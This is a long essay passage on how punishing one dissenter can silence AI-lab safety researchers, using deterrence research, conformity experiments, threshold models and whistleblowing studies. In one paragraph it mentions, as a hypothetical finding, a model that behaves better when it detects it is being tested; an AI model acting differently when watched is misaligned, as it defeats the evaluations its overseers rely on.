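Criminologists have measured how much an arrest changes people's perceived risk of being caught. In *Testing a Bayesian learning theory of deterrence among serious juvenile offenders* (2011), Anwar and Loughran used a model in which people start with an estimate and adjust it as evidence arrives. They found that committing one crime and being arrested for it raised an offender's perceived chance of being caught by 6.3 percent. Schubert and Mulvey, in *On Deterrence*, described the then-unpublished result as about 5 percent per arrest, and added that offenders who got away with a crime lowered their estimates. These changes are small for an event as memorable as an arrest, but serious offenders have usually committed many crimes, so one arrest adds little to what they know.

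An offender also experiences his own arrest firsthand. Matsueda, Kreager and Huizinga found that high-risk young people in Denver revised their estimates of risk in a similar way, based on their prior beliefs, their own experience and what they had observed. People therefore seem to learn from other people's cases, but the Denver study didn't measure how much a lab employee would learn from a colleague's dismissal.

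How much one punishment changes her estimate depends heavily on what she already knows, as a worked example shows. Statisticians often describe uncertainty about a probability with a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b). Here a works like a count of past dissents that led to a sanction, and b like a count of those that did not. The estimate of q is a ÷ (a + b). One more punished dissent adds 1 to a, so the new estimate is (a + 1) ÷ (a + b + 1).

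Three people on the researcher's team all put q at 5 percent. A veteran has Beta(5, 95), which is equivalent to having seen 100 dissents, five of them punished. The researcher has Beta(1, 19), based on last spring's transfer and 19 objections that went unpunished. A newcomer has Beta(0.25, 4.75), which represents a vague impression with as much weight as five observed cases. Then the lab punishes a dissenter, and all three believe the dissent was the reason. The table uses the earlier figures of $30,000 for the value of reporting and $400,000 for the cost of a sanction.

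| Team member | Weight of earlier evidence | Estimate of q before | Estimate of q after | Expected cost of reporting after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran | 100 cases | 5% | 6% | $23,800 | Reports |
| Researcher | 20 cases | 5% | 10% | $38,100 | Stays silent |
| Newcomer | 5 cases | 5% | 21% | $83,300 | Stays silent |

A survey the week before the punishment would have found the veteran and the newcomer giving the same estimate of the risk. The punishment barely changes the veteran's estimate but quadruples the newcomer's. A single case therefore matters most where dissent is rare and people have little evidence of how dissenters are treated, as is probably true in many AI labs, since the companies are young and have hired quickly.

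Seeing a dissenter go unpunished changes the estimate much less. If the newcomer had seen that instead of the punishment, her estimate would have fallen only from 5 to about 4 percent. After the punishment, it would take 11 unpunished dissents to bring her estimate back below the 7.5 percent threshold at which she reports, and six to bring the researcher's back below it. On a team with four open disagreements a year, that would take nearly three years for the newcomer and a year and a half for the researcher. It would take longer if the punishment made open disagreements rarer.

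These figures assume that everyone is sure the lab acted because of the dissent. Suppose instead that they think there is a 50 percent chance that the dissent was the reason, and otherwise count the case as a dissent that went unpunished. The newcomer's estimate then rises to 12.5 percent instead of 21, and she still stays silent. The researcher's rises to about 7 percent, which is just low enough for her to report. A believable explanation from the lab could therefore keep the researcher reporting even if she had serious doubts about it.

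Vagueness can also raise the perceived risk. For this reason, Loughran, Brame and colleagues (2015) suggested in *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* that the authorities might deter some crimes by leaving the chances of detection ambiguous. A lab with unclear rules may accidentally deter dissent in the same way.

The veteran's calm also depends on assuming that the lab still behaves as it did in the past. If the dismissal comes just after a change of leadership, she may decide that most of her 100 cases are no longer useful evidence. If she gives all 100 together the weight of only five, her estimate jumps to 21 percent, like the newcomer's.

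People must also decide which cases to count, which they cannot do by arithmetic alone. An OpenAI employee judging her own risk might compare the three dismissals there with the 394 staff who signed the July petition, which would give a rate below 1 percent. Or she might consider only the people who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. If there were ten of them, a number chosen purely for illustration, the dismissals of Korbak and Balesni would make the rate 20 percent. If she believes OpenAI's statement that it dismissed nobody for raising concerns, she should count none of the three as punished dissent.

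### From offenders to people doing their duty

Nearly all of this research is about people whose behavior others wanted to stop, such as young offenders, students who worked too slowly and players who kept their tokens. A safety researcher who reports a problem is doing what the lab hired her to do, which could make her either easier or harder to deter.

The researcher could be easier to deter than a thief or Schnake's students because she gives up so little by staying silent. A thief who stops stealing loses the money, and the students had to work harder to avoid punishment. The researcher only has to leave a paragraph out of a report. Most of the benefit of including it would have gone to other people, and quite possibly nobody will ever notice the omission.

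A sense of duty works in the opposite direction. Some people would feel ashamed to keep quiet, whatever their chances of success. The inequality can include this as an extra term, D, for what silence would cost them in their own eyes:

p × B + D > q × C

If D is $60,000, the left side rises from $30,000 to $90,000, and a person would keep reporting until she thought the chance of sanction was 22.5 percent. Even the newcomer, who puts that chance at 21 percent, would report. Someone with an even stronger sense of duty might report no matter what had happened to her colleague.

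The comparison with offenders is weaker still when colleagues consider the punishment unfair. In Treviño and Ball's experiment, the punished person had behaved unethically, and observers approved of a harsh response. Colleagues who think a lab has punished someone for honest work are unlikely to approve. Dickinson and colleagues note that punishing people for breaking a rule they consider useless may fail to change their behaviour or even backfire. Mooijman and Graham (2018) reviewed evidence that unjust punishment encourages misconduct, which leads managers to punish unjustly again. Reporting a safety problem is not misconduct, but resentment of an unjust punishment could similarly lead colleagues to protest instead of keeping quiet.

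One of the researchers behind a meta-analysis led by Edwyna Hill wrote in Carrier Management (2025) that observing mistreatment at work can have a surprisingly strong impact. But Lyubykh, Zhong and colleagues found in *Understanding the Impact of Witnessed Workplace Mistreatment* that observers' moral reactions are not straightforward, so we can't assume that anger always outweighs fear. A colleague can be furious with her managers and still decide not to send them her results.

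Safety staff probably respond to punishment in the same direction as offenders, so those who see dissent punished will tend to think it riskier, especially if they have seen little dissent before. The size of the effect may not carry over, and neither the 6.3 percent after an arrest nor the 0.58 from the laboratory is a sensible forecast for an AI lab. A sense of duty is also likely to protect some reports better than others. A researcher who finds clear proof that a model is dangerous will probably feel obliged to say so. If she has only six odd runs out of 200 and her software may be at fault, she can tell herself that there is nothing to report yet, so a fairly small rise in q may be enough to keep her quiet.

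## How silence spreads from one person to a team

Before the researcher with the six odd runs decides whether to speak up at the release meeting, she will look to see whether anyone else is about to object. Her colleagues may be watching her for the same reason. One person's silence can therefore lead to another's, and a dismissal that frightens only two or three people may silence a team of ten.

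### Losing an ally

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes experiments on what people do when everyone else in the room disagrees with them. The psychologist Solomon Asch seated a student among six to eight others and asked each of them to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The others were secretly working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. On average, the 123 students he tested went along with the group in more than a third of those rounds, though about a quarter of them never did. Asch then varied the size of the group and whether anyone else in it gave a different answer.

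| What the student faced | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No group pressure | Under 1% |
| One person giving wrong answers | 3.6% |
| Two people | 13.6% |
| Three people | 31.8% |
| Six to eight people | 36.8% |
| A majority, but one partner answered correctly | About 9% |
| A majority, but one dissenter was even more wrong | 9% |

In Asch's experiments, a single ally removed about three quarters of the students' errors. Students also found it much easier to give the correct answer when they heard someone pick an even worse line than the majority's. A safety critic who is often mistaken may therefore still be useful to a team, because colleagues who hear him disagree find it easier to disagree too. They may not realise how much they depend on him. Asch's students felt warmly towards their ally and said he inspired confidence, but denied that he was the reason they had resisted the majority.

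Two further versions of the experiment are closer to what happens when a lab punishes a critic. In one, the partner answered correctly for six rounds and then joined the majority. While he was answering correctly, 18 of 27 students never gave in to the majority. After he changed sides, the students gave in about as often as those who had never had a partner. In the other version, the partner left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean. Errors rose after he left, but by less than when the partner changed sides.

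A dismissed critic is like the partner who left. A critic who starts supporting every release after being demoted is more like the partner who changed sides. If Asch's result carries over, such a demotion could quieten the team more than a dismissal. However, Asch's partner left for a harmless appointment with the dean, while colleagues who watch a guard walk a critic out also learn something about their own risk.

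These are experiments, so the differences in the table come from what Asch's helpers did. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) cite an average error rate of 25 percent across 44 close replications of the basic version. In their own experiment, with 210 participants, the rate was 33 percent, and paying people for correct answers reduced it to 25 percent. In *The Limits of Conformity* (Franzen and Wöhner, 2026), 201 members of the public in Bern conformed almost as much as students do, and they conformed more when the others were well dressed and had prestigious jobs. Executives at a release meeting might have a similar effect.

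People may conform more when a question is both hard and important. Franzen and Mader describe an experiment by Baron and colleagues in which 90 people tried to identify suspects or describe figures they had seen, alongside two helpers who gave wrong answers. Offering money for accuracy halved conformity when the task was easy but increased it when the task was hard. The sample was small, and later studies of payment have had conflicting results. But if the result is right, a researcher with six ambiguous runs and a great deal at stake is in the situation where people conform most.

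The same experiments are also evidence of independence. *Rethinking conformity and imitation* points out that Asch's participants contradicted a unanimous group about two thirds of the time. But Asch asked every participant for an answer, so anyone who wanted to go along with the group had to say something he could see was false. At a release meeting, the researcher can go along by saying nothing, which is much easier on the conscience.

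Some of the pressure comes from having to disagree aloud. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), 14 students heard the majority's answers but wrote down their own, and they were wrong only 12.5 percent of the time. Nearly all assumed the experimenter would compare their answers with the group's, so even the written answers were not fully private. A manager who collected written views before a release meeting might receive objections that nobody would raise at the meeting.

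### Who speaks first

Asch's partner helped one person, but on a team, each person who objects may make it easier for the next. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this kind of chain in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point at which the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. In a lab, each extra objector could raise the chance that managers listen and lower the chance that they punish any one person.

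Suppose all ten members of a safety team are worried about a release, and their thresholds, the number of colleagues who must object before they will, run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 objects first. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, whose objection is enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have objected. If the lab dismisses the first person before the meeting, nobody objects. The other nine are as worried and as brave as before, but each is waiting for someone else to object first.

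A second person with threshold 0 can prevent this collapse, but only if someone else is willing to follow a lone objector. The table shows what happens to four teams of ten when the lab dismisses one person with threshold 0. Before the dismissal, all ten people in each team would have objected.

| Thresholds before the dismissal | Effect of the dismissal on the others | Who objects afterwards |
|---|---|---|
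| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | None | Nobody |
| 0, 0, 1, 2 … 8 | None | All nine |
| 0, 0, 2, 3 … 9 | None | One person |
| 0, 0, 1, 2 … 8 | Everyone except the other critic needs one more ally | One person |

In the third team, the remaining critic objects, but the next person would object only after two others had, so the chain stops there. The fourth team starts out like the second, where the dismissal silenced only the dismissed critic. This time, the dismissal also makes people slightly more cautious, as it would if they raised their estimates of the risk, and that silences eight of the nine. A lab that wants to know how fragile its team is should therefore ask who would object second, as well as who would object first.

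This is a model, and nobody knows the thresholds on a real team. The all-or-nothing results also depend on people following their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in who is in the group.

Suppose each of the nine people left in the first team has a 5 percent chance of objecting at any meeting for some incidental reason, such as a bad night's sleep. The chance that at least one of them objects is 37 percent at one meeting and 84 percent over four. Most of these accidental objections would prompt others. For example, if the person with threshold 5 objects, the people with thresholds 1 to 4 will join in. A team that loses its critic may therefore recover by luck if it has several meetings before a release, but it may have only one if the release is days away.

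### Mistaking silence for agreement

Colleagues, like managers, can mistake silence for consensus. If nine team members are all waiting for somebody else to object, each may take the others' silence for agreement. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately hold a view but believe that the others do not. The economist Timur Kuran developed the related idea of preference falsification, which means hiding what one wants because of how others would react.

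Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, tried to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. He argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition seems weak. The government then looks much more secure than it is, and a small event that makes the opposition seem larger can bring it down. Two years later, in *Now out of Never*, he applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. He wrote that people there had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising by hiding their views.

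A simple calculation shows how a safety team could mislead itself in the same way. Before the meeting, the researcher thinks it equally likely that five of her nine colleagues share her worry or that none of them does. Nobody speaks. If she assumes that each worried colleague would speak up half the time, the chance that all five would keep quiet is 1 in 32, so she concludes that there is about a 3 percent chance that anyone agrees with her. But if, since the dismissal, each worried colleague speaks up only 5 percent of the time, all five would keep quiet 77 percent of the time, and she should put the chance that they agree with her at 44 percent.

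She misreads today's silence by assuming that people are still as frank as they were last year. She knows that she has become more careful, but she may not realise that the others have too. If she then decides that a software fault must explain her six runs, since nobody else seems bothered, she may stop doubting the release altogether. She would then have no concern to withhold, so a survey asking whether she had kept one to herself would not count her.

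Kuran's evidence is historical, and he was writing about whole countries in which strangers could not safely tell each other what they thought. Ten colleagues who eat lunch together can safely talk about their concerns. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, most of those who had kept quiet about a problem knew of others who were also uncomfortable raising it. People on a close team may therefore understand one another's silence. Executives who see only the meeting are more likely to be misled, because the team is hiding its concerns from them.

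### Rules that nobody tests

A team that has been quiet for long enough may start to treat silence as a rule. After last spring's transfer, people on the researcher's team might begin to say that nobody objects in the last two weeks before a release. A colleague who joins in the autumn learns this rule as part of the job's routine. She never met the man who was transferred, and she doesn't know that the rule rests on his case alone or that the reason for his transfer was never clear.

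The management scholars James Detert and Amy Edmondson use the term "implicit voice theories" for untested beliefs about when speaking up is unsafe. Such beliefs are hard to correct because the people who hold them avoid the situations that could prove them wrong. A team that wrongly believes it is unsafe to object late would find out only when somebody did it. The belief may also have been sensible under a previous manager and persisted after she left.

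These beliefs can take hold on little evidence. *Encouraging employees to report unethical conduct internally* (Mayer, Nurmohamed and colleagues, 2013) draws on a 2009 argument by Kish-Gephart and colleagues that employees stay silent by default. They argue that people automatically feel some fear when they think of raising even a routine matter with someone of higher status. A discouraging sign from either a boss or colleagues may then be enough to keep them quiet, whereas speaking up requires encouragement from both.

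Mayer and colleagues tested that prediction in two surveys and an experiment. In the first survey, 197 new sales staff at a food company said how likely they would be to report misconduct. Those who rated their supervisor as ethical were more likely to say they would report it, but only if they also thought well of their coworkers. Stated intentions are weak evidence of behavior, though. An earlier meta-analysis cited by Mayer and colleagues found that people with supportive supervisors were more likely to say they would report wrongdoing but slightly less likely to have done so.

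The second survey asked about real behaviour. Of 33,756 employees at 16 manufacturing and technology firms, 6,554 had seen misconduct in the past year, and 51 percent of those had reported it. According to the University of Michigan's *Blowing the whistle on bad behavior takes more than guts*, 65 percent of witnesses who rated both their supervisor and their coworkers as highly ethical reported the misconduct, compared with 40 percent of those who rated either as low. When coworkers were rated poorly, having an ethical supervisor made little difference.

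Both surveys show correlations, and causation could run the other way. Someone who reports a problem and gets a decent response will probably think better of her boss. But the pattern fits the idea that a voice climate depends on the team as well as its manager. If so, a team might stay quiet even after the lab replaced a manager who had punished a critic.

### Fear or futility?

Dismissing a critic can silence colleagues by making them afraid to report problems or by convincing them that reporting is pointless, but it does not always do both. If the lab then quietly fixes the flaw the critic found, colleagues who know about the fix will be more afraid than before the dismissal but less convinced that reporting is pointless.

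The third study by Mayer and colleagues was an experiment that measured both beliefs. Each of 116 participants, mostly young adults, joined what seemed to be an online team of six competing for a $300 prize. The experimenters played the other five members. The rules forbade using the internet. The team's leader sent a message that stressed either doing things the right way or winning. Halfway through, a teammate announced that he had looked up the answer on his phone, and three others either objected or congratulated him.

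At the end, an experimenter asked participants in writing whether any issues had come up, and 47 percent mentioned the cheating. The leader's message about doing things the right way increased reporting only when teammates had objected to the cheating. This result supports the surveys on that point, and the cause is clear in the experiment because the researchers chose the messages.

Participants also rated how much they had feared retaliation or being seen as a snitch, and how strongly they had believed that reporting would achieve nothing. In the researchers' analysis, fear helped explain why the combination of an ethical leader and ethical teammates increased reporting, but the belief that reporting was futile did not.

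The result for fear is fragile. The simple correlation between fear and reporting was close to zero (−0.06), and a link appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as whether participants worked full time. This part of the experiment is also correlational, because the researchers randomly assigned the messages but not the fear. The second survey gives better support because it was much larger. In that survey, witnesses who expected management to see them as troublemakers, or coworkers to see them as snitches, were less likely to have reported what they saw.

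The experiment's design may explain its result for futility. The experimenter asked a direct question and was certain to read the answer, so participants had little reason to feel that nobody would listen. A researcher whose manager has ignored three of her reports has more reason to feel that way. The analysis also tested only whether futility explained the combined effect of the leader and the teammates, not whether futility silences people in general. Employees in the large surveys mention futility at least as often as fear, and Mayer himself, in the university's account of the work, named it as one of the two main reasons people fail to speak up. The experiment is some evidence that coworkers influence reporting through fear, but it doesn't show that futility is unimportant.

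### Colleagues punish too

In that experiment, teammates' messages affected participants' fear much more than the leader's messages did. This makes sense if people fear one another as well as their employer. It also fits the cold shoulders that employees described in the US workplace survey of 2022–23.

Experiments suggest that people react this way even when they have nothing to hide. In *Peer Ostracism as a Sanction Against Wrongdoers and Whistleblowers*, Curtis, Robertson and colleagues (2020) asked participants to imagine that one coworker had stolen something and another had reported it. The participants had no part in the theft or the report. In both experiments, they were more willing to ostracise the person who reported the theft than the thief.

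In *Who Gets Stitches?*, Sommerfeldt (2021) studied how reporting a coworker affects teamwork. Participants imagined installing a sprinkler system with three other employees of a landscaping company. One lost his place on the team after another reported him for breaking the rules. Participants were then less willing to cooperate with the whistleblower than with the third coworker, who had seen nothing. They were even less willing if the company had paid the whistleblower $300, because they saw the motive as selfish.

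When Sommerfeldt hid the whistleblower's identity, participants treated everyone as a possible whistleblower and became less willing to cooperate with all of them. A second experiment with a larger group gave the same result. An anonymous channel may protect a reporter from her managers but leave her whole team a little more suspicious of one another. That could be a serious problem on a small safety team, where people depend on colleagues to check their code and share test results.

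All four experiments used imaginary workplaces, and people may be kinder to a real colleague they have known for years. The experiments were also about reporting a coworker's misconduct, whereas a researcher who says that a model behaves oddly isn't accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Her colleagues may still resent her, because a delayed release can make them lose months of work and perhaps some of the value of their shares.

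Colleagues can also keep someone quiet without threatening her. *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation* (Bergemann and Aven, 2023) used a 2010 survey of US federal employees to study 2,901 people who knew of illegal or wasteful activity by another government employee. Of these, 54 percent had reported it. The study compared those who strongly agreed that their work unit had a spirit of cooperation and teamwork with those who strongly disagreed.

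| Where the wrongdoer worked | Reporting rate, least cohesive units | Reporting rate, most cohesive units |
|---|---|---|
| In the witness's own workgroup | 61% | 48% |
| Outside it | 42% | 59% |

People in close groups were less likely to report wrongdoing by a member of the group and more likely to report it by an outsider. Bergemann and Aven attribute the first difference to loyalty and the second to the confidence that comes from having supportive colleagues. These are correlations based on a single survey question about teamwork, and reporting a colleague could itself damage relations within the group. The researchers checked for this by excluding people who had faced a bad reaction after reporting, and the pattern remained. In a later experiment, 294 working adults read about a close or divided team and a wrongdoer inside or outside it. The same pattern appeared, but the experiment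 measured only what people said they would do.

Closeness within a safety team could therefore make it easier or harder to speak up. A loyal team may give the researcher the confidence to say that her six runs point to a mistake in how another department trained the model. But she may hesitate if she thinks the runs suggest that her own team's tests were careless, or that her manager misled the executives, because she would be exposing people she is close to. Losing a colleague may also draw a team closer together, which could make its members more willing to challenge the executives but more reluctant to reveal one another's mistakes.

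## What happened to reporting in other fields after someone was punished

Measuring the effect directly would require punishing a critic in a random half of a few hundred similar teams, then counting the other members' reports over the next year. No employer would agree to this. The laboratory experiments described earlier have a similar design, but the experimenters punished people for working slowly or keeping tokens, not for reporting a problem.

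Most of the available evidence comes from people in other jobs, after an employer, a politician or a prosecutor targeted one of their peers. Economists have also studied what happens to complaints when a change in unemployment benefits makes losing a job more or less costly. In the earlier inequality, such a change alters C, the harm a sanction would do, but leaves q, the chance of a sanction, roughly the same.

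People tend to overestimate how readily they would report wrongdoing, so studies that count the reports hospitals sent in deserve more weight than studies that ask nurses whether they would report.

### Union organisers and secret ballots

An employee who organises a union resembles a safety critic in some ways. Her colleagues know who she is, her managers may want her to stop, and the whole workplace hears about it if she loses her job. American law forbids employers to fire people for organising, but they are often accused of doing so. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, matched such accusations with union elections from 2020 to 2022. Employers were charged with illegal firing in 14 percent of the elections on a narrow definition and 24 percent on a broad one. In workplaces with at least 50 eligible voters, the figures were 19 and 30 percent.

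For *Union Representation Elections*, Goldberg, Getman and Brett studied 31 elections and interviewed more than 1,000 employees. They found that unlawful campaigning, which can include threatening or dismissing union supporters, had no greater effect on votes than lawful campaigning did. This is evidence against the idea that these dismissals frighten colleagues, because a union should lose votes after a dismissal if they do. They recommended that the labour board stop trying to distinguish between lawful and unlawful campaigning.

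The result is weaker evidence about dismissals than it appears. Goldberg and colleagues compared unlawful campaigns with lawful ones, so they would have missed the effect of a dismissal if lawful campaigns frightened people as much as unlawful ones did. There may also have been few dismissals to study. At the 2020–22 rate of charges, only four to seven of the 31 elections would have involved one.

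Union votes are also secret. A frightened employee can stop wearing her union badge, avoid the organiser's friends at lunch and still vote yes. Asch's students were also more independent when they could write their answers down. At a release meeting, however, everyone can see which safety researchers object. The null result is therefore compatible with a strong effect on open disagreement. It also suggests that researchers might still vote honestly in a secret ballot on whether a model is ready for release, even if a colleague's dismissal had stopped them from objecting in the meeting.

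*The Impact of Employer Opposition on Union Certification Win Rates* found a larger difference between public and private employers. Unions won 85 percent of elections in the public sector and 48 percent in the private sector, and the report attributed most of this to employers' tactics. But private employers who oppose a union don't only dismiss people. They also hire consultants, for example, and have supervisors campaign against it. Public employees may also differ from private ones in how much they want a union and how easily they could lose their jobs, so we can't tell how many of the 37 points come from dismissals.

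Cooke (1985), in *Union Organizing and Public Policy*, tested whether discriminatory discharges affected a union's chances of securing a first contract once it had won its election. But a contract also depends on the employer. An employer hostile enough to dismiss an organiser would probably bargain hard anyway, so a union could fail to get a contract even if none of its members had fallen silent.

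### Scientists whose grants Congress questioned

Scientists resemble AI safety researchers more than most union voters do. One group of scientists attracted hostile political attention but lost no funding. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed cancelling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Four were for studies of sexual behaviour. His amendment failed by two votes. In October, members of Congress asked the NIH's director to justify ten grants. A committee staffer then sent the NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list.

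Republicans apologised and asked the NIH to ignore the list. The director reviewed every grant anyway and found them all scientifically sound. The researchers on the list had been frightened and had received some publicity, but they kept their funding.

For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 of the researchers about what they did next, then sent a survey to all 162 people involved in the two episodes, of whom 82 replied. Fifty-one percent said they now removed "red flag" words from the titles and summaries of their grant applications. Seven percent had reframed studies to make them less sensitive, and 17 percent had dropped studies or decided not to renew them. Four people said they had changed careers or moved abroad because of the controversy.

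Fifty-five percent of the researchers agreed that the NIH had become less likely to fund research on sexual behaviour, but only 34 percent thought their own chances of funding had fallen. Kempner's explanation is that many had calmed their fears by censoring themselves. A researcher who has taken the dangerous words out of her application can reasonably feel safer than a colleague who hasn't.

The rewording is especially relevant to a lab. One researcher told Kempner, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'." The researcher with the six odd runs could similarly write that the model "shows some sensitivity to prompt wording" and leave out that it behaves better when there are signs that someone is testing it. Anyone counting reports would see no drop, because she would still file hers on time, but an executive reading it would have no reason to delay the release.

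NIH staff often advised applicants to avoid the sensitive words. Most researchers who did so considered the change cosmetic, but a few thought the advice sometimes amounted to proposing a different project. A well-meaning manager could have the same effect on a safety team by suggesting softer wording to get a finding past the executives.

Rewording applications also removes evidence of the silence. Kempner could not search the NIH's database to check whether it was funding fewer studies of sexuality, because applicants had taken out the words she would have searched for.

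Her figures rely on people's recollections of their own behaviour two or three years earlier, and she had no comparison group. She wrote that the study could not show the controversy had caused the self-censorship. Other government policies that year also discouraged research on sex, and scientists routinely adjust applications to suit funders. Those who replied may not have been typical either. Three people refused to take part because they feared someone might subpoena the data, while eight were eager to join. About a tenth of the respondents felt only pride at being on the list, although even the defiant ones censored themselves to some extent.

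Kempner's respondents were themselves targets, so most of what she found is specific deterrence. She noted that the effect on students, junior researchers and scientists who were not on the list remained unknown. These groups correspond to a punished critic's colleagues. They had less reason to be afraid than someone on the list, but many of them had less secure jobs.

Researchers may well know somebody who has been in trouble over their work. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites a national survey in which between 4 and 11 percent of US faculty said an institution had disciplined them, or threatened to, over teaching or research. At 4 percent, a department of 25 would have one such person on average. The survey did not test whether their colleagues became quieter.

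### Nurses after RaDonda Vaught's conviction

In 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, needed a sedative called Versed for a patient. She typed "VE" into an automated medicine cabinet, but nothing came up because the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She used an override, searched again and took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles. The patient died. Vaught reported the mistake immediately, and the hospital dismissed her eight days later. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult, and a judge later sentenced her to three years' probation.

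Vaught had reported her own mistake rather than objected to someone else's decision, so the closest equivalent in a lab would be a researcher who admits that her faulty test let a dangerous model through. Prosecutors charged Vaught for the error, not for reporting it, but many nurses saw a colleague who had followed the reporting rules and ended up with a criminal record.

Nursing organisations expected less reporting after a nurse was convicted for a medical error. Linda Aiken, a professor of nursing and sociology, said in the Inquirer's *Nurses quitting jobs after nurse was convicted for medical error* that "everybody agrees" the conviction would discourage reports of errors and near misses.

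*This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe* (Dekeseredy, Haggerty and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with eight nurses at one teaching hospital between May and July 2022. All eight thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses reported errors. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over small mistakes that nobody would have noticed if the nurses hadn't admitted them. An operating-room nurse with ten years' experience asked, "Are you then going to report anything?"

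Several described changes unrelated to reporting. They said they would be slower to override a medicine cabinet, and some said they would no longer accept a doctor's spoken order, even if waiting for a written one delayed treatment. Researchers at a lab could become similarly cautious after a colleague is dismissed. A researcher might ask for written approval before every conversation with an outside evaluator, which would protect her but slow testing.

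We can't tell from eight volunteers at one hospital how common these reactions were. The interviewer, herself a nurse, also asked them directly about the effect of the case, which probably encouraged them to find one. Paradiso (2022) points out in *Rebuilding trust in just culture* that nurses were worried about blame long before the verdict. Dekeseredy and colleagues cite an older survey from Washington State, where the nurse Kimberly Hiatt had killed herself in 2011, seven months after a fatal dosing mistake. Half of the nurses who answered thought a mistake would be held against them, and nearly a third were hesitant to report errors because of punishment and how senior managers might react. There is no survey from before Hiatt's case, so we can't tell how many were already hesitant.

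Counts of actual reports, however, don't clearly show that the verdict reduced reporting. Pennsylvania requires its hospitals to report patient-safety incidents to a state database, the largest of its kind in the United States. Kepner, a data scientist at the state's Patient Safety Authority, calculated that hospitals sent in 27.9 reports per 1,000 patient days in 2022, 5.4 percent fewer than in 2021. This was the third fall in a row, so the decline had begun well before the verdict. Three facilities also accounted for more than half of the fall in the state's total number of reports that year.

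The pattern within 2022 also doesn't fit a lasting chill. The rate for the whole year was 0.3 points higher than the rate for the first half alone, so hospitals seem to have reported slightly more in the second half, when Vaught's case was widely known among nurses. *Patient Safety Trends in 2023* (Kepner and Jones, 2024) gives a rate of 30.0 for the first half of 2023, about 9 percent above the first half of 2022. Medication errors, the kind of mistake that led to Vaught's conviction, grew more as a share of all reports than any other type of event.

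Becker's Hospital Review's *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?* reports a similar result at two hospital groups outside Pennsylvania. Staff at Hackensack Meridian Health, in New Jersey, and at Cleveland Clinic filed more error reports in the year after the verdict. Managers at Hackensack attributed the increase partly to the decline of COVID-19, which had left staff little time for paperwork. They had also made the reporting software easier to use and begun recognising an employee each month for catching a problem early.

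These figures don't rule out a smaller effect. Reports might have risen even faster without the conviction, or nurses might have kept quiet for a few weeks in the spring of 2022, which would not be visible in half-yearly figures. Hospitals with rising numbers are also more likely to talk to a trade magazine. The state's figures combine reports by all kinds of staff about all kinds of events, so reporting by nurses who had made a serious mistake could have fallen while the total rose. Still, the experts predicted an effect large enough to harm patient safety, and the largest American database shows no sign of a lasting one.

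Reporting may have held up despite the nurses' fear because they were describing the case they feared most, a fatal mistake, while nearly all reports are about much smaller things. About 96 percent of Pennsylvania's reports in 2023 described incidents that the state does not classify as serious. Hospital rules could also have kept reports coming, since filing a report is a routine part of a nurse's job and a hospital that finds an unreported error may punish the nurse for concealing it. By contrast, a lab researcher who decides that six odd runs are not worth mentioning has usually broken no rule.

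The nurses were also reacting to news about someone few of them had ever met, and most could tell themselves that their own hospital would have behaved better. Colleagues of a dismissed researcher, by contrast, know the employer and may have to meet with the manager who made the decision.

### Harassment complaints when losing a job costs more

Anonymous surveys suggest that at least 1 in 28 American workers experiences sexual harassment at work each year, but only about 1 in 11,000 files a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces discrimination law. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) tested whether fear of losing their jobs keeps some harassed workers from reporting it. The final version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in March 2026.

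Nobody can count the charges that workers never file, so Dahl and Knepper looked at the strength of the charges that workers did file. In their model, a worker reports harassment only if it is severe or clear enough to justify the risk of losing her job. When losing the job would hurt her more, she needs a stronger case to report, so the weakest cases are the first to go unreported and the remaining charges are stronger on average.

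Suppose 100 people would file charges and 21 of the charges would have merit, meaning that the employer settles or the agency finds reasonable cause. If fear stops 25 people with weak cases from filing, the agency receives 75 charges, and the 21 with merit make up 28 percent of them. A rise in the share of charges with merit from 21 to 28 percent can therefore be a sign that a quarter of the people who would have filed did not.

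North Carolina provided the test in July 2013, when its unemployment fund was short of money and the state cut benefits. The maximum weekly benefit fell from $535 to $350 and the maximum period from 26 weeks to 20, so someone who lost her job could collect about $7,000 at most, down from $14,000. The cut made dismissal more damaging to workers without giving employers a new reason to dismiss people who complained.

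The share of harassment charges with merit then rose by 7 percentage points from a base of 21 percent, compared with Southern states that had not changed their benefits. The rise was more than 8 points when Dahl and Knepper instead compared North Carolina with a weighted mix of states whose job markets had been similar. The increase lasted at least three years.

Dahl and Knepper used this to estimate how many charges were missing. Workers in North Carolina filed 778 charges after the cut, and 192 had merit. Another 307 charges without merit, about 28 percent of the new total, would have brought the merit rate back down by 7 points. They call this estimate conservative because it assumes that none of the missing charges would have had merit. If one in ten did, the same formula gives about 705 missing charges.

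These were real charges rather than survey answers, and a budget problem unrelated to harassment caused the change. But the number of charges in North Carolina barely changed, whereas in the example above it fell from 100 to 75. Dahl and Knepper suggest that employers who know their workers are afraid do less to prevent harassment, and that some of the additional victims file charges. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute by counting charges, because the model allows the number to rise, fall or stay the same.

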